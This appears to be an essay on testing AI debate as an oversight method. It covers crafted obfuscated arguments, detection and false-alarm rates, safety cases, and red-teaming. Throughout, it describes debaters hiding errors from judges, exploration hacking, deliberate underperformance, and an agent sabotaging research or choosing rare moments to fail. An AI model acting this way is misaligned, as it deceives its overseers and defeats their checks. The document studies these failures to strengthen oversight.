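An experimenter can teach a model to obfuscate using crafted argument trees, rather than wait for it to discover obfuscation unaided, then reward it for winning debates and save copies during training. Honest opponents would look for errors in each copy's arguments and in sound arguments of similar length. If they found the errors about as often in later copies' arguments as in earlier ones, the crafted trees would be a good stand-in for the trained ones. If they found them less and less often, the model would have learned better places to hide errors than the people who wrote the crafted trees had used.

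The model might also abandon the recipe. It could start to bluff, which would support the argument about easy wins, or it could simply give correct answers, as Kenton and colleagues' solver did when instructed to be wrong. The experimenter could prevent the second outcome by rewarding the model only for wrong answers that the judge accepts, as OpenAI did with the "sneaky" provers in its prover-verifier games. That would measure how much training can improve deliberate deception. A second run in which the model chose its own answers would show how often it lies when it doesn't have to.

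The experimenter should train the opponent too. Against a fixed opponent, the model might learn a few subclaims that that particular opponent can't assess, and the location rate would fall for a reason that wouldn't apply to a normal debate. To check for this, the experimenter could give the same arguments to an opponent from a different model family. If that opponent found the errors easily, the arguments would be exploiting a shared blind spot of the kind Wu and colleagues' results suggest, and would not be obfuscated in Barnes and Christiano's sense.

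## What does a catch rate on crafted arguments say about the real error rate?

Most experimenters will have a catch rate from crafted arguments but no trained debater to compare it with. That rate predicts how often debate would catch a trained debater's flawed arguments only if the crafted arguments contain similar flaws in similar proportions. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't give the error rate, which also depends on how often the debater defends wrong answers and how often the judge accepts right ones.

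### The same judge with a different mix of flaws

Suppose we sort flawed arguments into classes, and the judge rejects a share d_k of the arguments in class k. If class k makes up a share p_k of the crafted arguments, the test measures a detection rate of Σ p_k d_k, which weights each class's rate by how common the class is. If class k makes up a share q_k of a trained debater's flawed arguments, the rate we care about is Σ q_k d_k. The table gives an invented example.

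| Kind of flaw | Detection rate | Share of crafted arguments | Share of trained debater's arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading framing | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Single error | 70% | 60% | 15% |
| Obfuscated argument | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| **Overall detection rate** | | **64%** | **31%** |

The judge catches each kind of flaw at the same rate in both cases, but its overall catch rate falls by 33 points because 60% of the arguments have moved into the kind it catches least often. The two overall rates can differ by at most the share of arguments that changes kind multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest catch rates for any kind. Here that limit is 60% of 70 points, or 42 points. If the judge caught all three kinds about equally often, changing the mix would hardly affect the overall rate.

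Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect, which Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, define as variation in a test's performance between settings. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) compared a DNA test for a common stomach bacterium with pathologists' examination of tissue samples under a microscope. The pathologists found 96.2% of the infections in a group of Portuguese patients and 66.3% in a group from Mozambique.

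The probable reason is that more of the Mozambican infections were mild. Among infections that both methods found, 20.6% were mild in Mozambique and 5.0% in Portugal. But the pathologists could grade only the infections they could see, so nobody knows how mild the missed ones were. Similarly, a tester who sorts flaws into classes can't classify the flaws that nobody finds.

### What reweighting can repair

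A tester who knows how often the trained debater uses each class of argument can correct the estimate without writing new arguments. The test has already measured the catch rate for each class, so the tester only has to change the weights from 20%, 60% and 20% to 5%, 15% and 80%.

The corrected figure is less precise. In a test with 100 crafted arguments, only 20 would be obfuscated, and the judge would have caught four of them. The true catch rate for that class could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. Since the class now has a weight of 80%, the overall rate could be from 21% to 48%, even if the other two class rates are exact. A tester who expects trained debaters to obfuscate should write many more obfuscated arguments than a balanced test would contain.

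Reweighting also assumes that the judge catches crafted and trained flaws of the same class equally often. This may not hold, because models caught Wu and colleagues' inserted multiplication errors much more often than real ones that looked the same.

The weights are hard to measure. Suppose 80 of every 100 arguments from the trained debater are obfuscated, and the rest rely on misleading framing or a single error. If annotators recognise only a quarter of the obfuscated arguments but all of the others, and leave out whatever they can't classify, they would sort 40 arguments, half of them obfuscated. Reweighting would then give a detection rate of 47.5% instead of 31%. Annotators can avoid this by using questions with known answers and, when they can't find the flaw in an argument for a wrong answer, putting that argument in a separate class instead of dropping it.

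Reweighting the test results doesn't help if the debater learns a tactic in training that the test lacks, because nobody has measured how often the judge catches it. Suppose 30% of the trained debater's flawed arguments use such a tactic and the rest follow the mix in the table. The overall detection rate could then range from 22%, if the judge never catches the new tactic, to 52%, if it always does. If 90% use it, the range is 3% to 93%. New tactics can become this common, as forged approval did when Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic.

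### If the debater can choose

The trained mix can also change during training. Training rewards arguments that the judge accepts, so it should push a dishonest debater towards the kind of flaw that the judge catches least often. A tester can allow for this by using the lowest class rate, which is 20% in the example, because no mix of these three classes would bring detection below it.

This is a worst case, not a forecast, because the debater may never learn to obfuscate, or may get more reward for giving right answers.

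The limit also applies only to the classes tested, and each class's rate is an average. A judge who catches 20% of obfuscated arguments might catch 35% of those that rest on one sort of subclaim and 5% of those that rest on another. A debater that learned to use only the second sort could bring detection down to 5%. Finer classes would reveal this, but each would contain fewer arguments, which makes the lowest rate less reliable. With ten classes of 20 arguments each and a true detection rate of 70% in all ten, the lowest observed rate would typically be about 55%. The tester can guard against this by writing new arguments for the class with the lowest rate and measuring it again.

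### Why detection needs the false alarm rate

Suppose a judge rejects every argument with more than 20 steps. It catches every long obfuscated argument but also rejects every long honest one. Its overall false alarm rate could still be low. If 90 of the 100 sound arguments in the test are short and the judge accepts them all, the rate is only 10%. The tester therefore has to report false alarms for long arguments separately.

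A simple way to combine the two rates is to subtract the false alarm rate from the detection rate. Statisticians call the result Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge who rejects sound and flawed arguments equally often. On long arguments, the judge who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%, and a judge who rejects 20% of both obfuscated and honest arguments has a detection rate of 20%, but both score 0 because neither can tell the two kinds of argument apart.

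Accuracy alone can be just as misleading. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers consider a judge that always agrees with the solver. If the solver is right 60.8% of the time, the judge is too, although it detects no errors. The researchers had used macro-F1 instead of accuracy, but Julian Michael objected that it favours judges who divide their verdicts evenly. When the researchers recalculated their results with Youden's J, debate still beat consultancy in all five combinations where they had reported an improvement.

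If a debater in training earns one point whenever the judge accepts its argument, J is its average score for sound arguments minus its average score for flawed ones. If the false alarm rate in the invented example is 20%, an honest debater averages 0.44 points more than one using the crafted mix of flaws, 0.11 more than one using the trained mix, and no more than one that always obfuscates. A developer who looked only at the crafted test would think that training strongly favoured honesty.

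Elasky and colleagues consider false alarms the less harmful error in training, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. This is reasonable if false alarms are equally likely for all sound arguments. If they occur mostly on long ones, the model will learn to avoid answers that need a long argument, and may instead give a wrong answer with a short one.

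### From detection rate to error rate

A system can have a low error rate even when its overseer detects nothing. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a scheme called OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right just as often. They propose measuring how much better a system scores when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. OpenTrust would get zero on this measure because the judge believes the system whichever answer it defends.

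To calculate an error rate, we also need to know how often the debater argues for a wrong answer. If this share is w, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, the judge accepts a wrong answer on w(1 − d) of all questions and a right answer on (1 − w)(1 − f). With a detection rate of 31% and a false alarm rate of 20%, about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong if the debater argues for a wrong answer on one question in ten, and 46% are wrong if it does so on half of the questions.

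A test with crafted arguments can't measure w, because the experimenter decides which debaters defend wrong answers. It can only indicate whether training is likely to raise or lower w, by showing how much the judge favours honest arguments. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that their own benchmark and earlier debate experiments work only if current models can imitate dishonest behaviour reasonably well when told to.

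### Four checks on the arguments

The detection rate is informative only if the crafted arguments are obfuscated. A tester can check this against four conditions, based on Barnes and Christiano's description of obfuscated arguments and the honest ones they resemble.

1. The honest debater knows the right answer. The tester should ask for its answer before the debate, because a debater that doesn't know may lose through ignorance. Simply telling it the answer is a poor substitute. Barnes and Christiano were concerned with experts who have a feel for the subject, and a debater that has only been told the answer lacks this.
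2. The flaw is real. An experiment or a proof should establish that the conclusion is false, and someone outside the debate should confirm that the question has no reasonable reading on which it is true. Otherwise the test may treat a sound argument as one with a perfectly hidden flaw.
3. The author can't locate the flaw either. After writing the argument, the author names the step most likely to be wrong and earns a bonus if an expert confirms the error. If authors do much better at this than honest debaters, they have planted their flaws and can steer the debate away from them.
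4. The flawed arguments match honest ones in length. They should also be equally fragile, meaning that the same number of mistakes would overturn them. To test the match, the tester can give a simple program only the length and layout of each argument. If the program can tell the flawed ones from the sound ones, the judge may be using the same clues.

Going further and discarding every argument that an honest debater discredits would be a mistake, even though Barnes and Christiano's definition excludes some of these. Discarding them all would remove cases where debate worked, so the catch rate would be low however well debate performed.

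### What it means when red-teamers fail

If a red-teamer wins with an argument that passes these checks, the debate format has a weakness, at least with that judge. One clear example can establish this, however many attempts it took, but it doesn't show how common such arguments would be in training. If the red-teamers fail, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have lacked skill, time or a good idea.

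The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red-teaming can overlook risks, since teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs. The results can also depend heavily on the team's members, their instructions and the number of attack rounds. Debate tests have all of these problems, and trained debaters also get far more attempts than human red teams do. If a tactic appears once in a thousand debates, a team that holds 50 debates has about a 5% chance of seeing it, while a training run of 50,000 debates would include it about 50 times.

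Failures can still be strong evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a result can change our beliefs for a given testing budget. If the suspected failure rate is high enough, a modest test with no failures is stronger evidence than a single confirmed failure. Below some rate, no fixed test of practical size is enough.

How strongly failed attacks support a debate format depends on how often red-teamers would beat a weak one. Suppose they never beat a sound format but beat a weak one in 10% of attempts. Fifty failures in a row are then about 194 times as likely with the sound format, which is strong evidence that the format is sound. If red-teamers would beat the weak format in only 0.1% of attempts, the same fifty failures are only 1.05 times as likely with the sound format, so we learn almost nothing from them.

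Even the first calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. Suppose instead that half of all red teams could never exploit the weakness. At least half of the teams would then fail against the weak format, so one team's failure would be at most twice as likely with the sound format as with the weak one, however many attempts that team made.

The tester therefore needs evidence that the team would have succeeded against a weak format. One way to get it is to have the same people attack a format with a known weakness, such as the free-text physics debates, in which dishonest players did well by being evasive. If the team can't win there, its failure against a better format is very weak evidence that the better format is sound. A win would give us some reason to trust the team's failures, though only for weaknesses that people of similar ability could exploit.

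### What a safety case would need

The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues describes a concrete use for an error rate. In their scenario, an AI company runs a research agent in a sealed data centre. Developers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent will sabotage research by producing false results.

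The sketch limits the agent's error rate to ε′ when training ends and to a slightly higher ε during use, when training continues. Buhl and colleagues also have to argue that serious sabotage would take at least Z bad actions and that the agent can't take that many in one run. They assume every mistake does as much damage as possible, because nobody can tell in advance which mistakes would be harmful.

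Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and sabotage needs 50 bad ones. With an error rate of 0.1%, we would expect ten bad actions, well short of 50. With an error rate of 1%, we would expect 100, which is more than enough. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen cases from the trained agent and find no mistakes. Crafted arguments can't replace these cases, however many the judge catches, because the error rate ε′ describes the agent's own actions.

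The sketch does give red-teaming a small role. Buhl and colleagues imagine a full version of debate that explores every argument and counterargument, which would take an enormous amount of computation, and assume it would usually reach the truth. They would use red-teaming as evidence that they haven't missed a way for this version to fail. But they want a proof that the short debates used in training give nearly the same answers as the full version. For that, they were counting on prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had not yet published. It works only for stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues list as an open question for experiments whether obfuscated arguments emerge in practice.

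A test with crafted arguments could therefore do more to undermine this safety case than to support it. Repeated wins by red-teamers using obfuscated arguments would cast serious doubt on the claim that the game rewards correct answers. But even if the red-teamers lost, the developers would still have to show that training had found the best strategies for both players.

One obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn reward so that training doesn't reinforce it. This would also distort any estimate of the trained debater's mix of flaws, because the sample would be missing any tactic the model held back. Buhl and colleagues suggest several safeguards but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. The problem remained open in 2026, when Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the recovery of models that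 the researchers had set up to underperform on certain topics.

### Random failures and chosen failures

The same error rate can be harmless or dangerous depending on where the errors occur. In a May 2025 post about its alignment research, UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed. In the worst case for safety, a capable model can choose where to fail.

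In the final check of Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developers hold several debates about the agent's paper and use it only if it passes every time. Suppose they hold ten, and each debate catches false papers 31% of the time. If the results are independent, a false paper has only a 2.4% chance of passing all ten. But the 31% could also mean that the judge always catches some kinds of false paper and never catches others. A false paper of a kind the judge never catches would pass all ten debates, and an agent that understood its judge would write only that kind. Repeating the debate also rejects more sound papers. If each debate independently has a 20% chance of rejecting a sound paper, only 11% of sound papers would pass all ten.

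Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to cancel out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones. A tester can distinguish the two by holding several debates about each crafted argument. If the judge catches every argument about 31% of the time, most of its errors are random. If it catches some arguments every time and others never, its errors are systematic, and a strategic debater would copy the arguments that always get through. Both cases can produce the same average detection rate, so the tester should report the results for each argument.

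An agent could also choose when to fail. An average error rate of 0.1% over 100 runs of 10,000 actions allows 1,000 bad actions, or about ten per run if they are spread randomly. But an agent that behaved well on almost every question could take 50 bad actions in a single run and still keep its average error rate far below 0.1%. Resetting the data centre between runs makes it harder for the agent to coordinate bad actions across runs, but an agent that misbehaved only on one rare kind of question wouldn't need to coordinate them.

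UK AISI describes a form of red-teaming that would come closer to testing this. The red team trains a model to have bad goals, using any data and methods it likes within a limit on computing power. Other researchers then apply the alignment method without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. To test debate this way, the red team could train a model to obfuscate only on certain subjects, and the researchers could see whether debate training removed the obfuscation.

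The questions would still need known answers, and UK AISI warns that alignment methods may do unusually well on tasks people can easily oversee, and that such tasks may not reveal how the methods fail. It suggests, among other things, using theory to argue that a method will work on harder tasks, and experiments to test the theory's assumptions. For debate, researchers could make small changes to the judgements about individual subclaims and measure how often the final answer changes, without needing to know the right answer.
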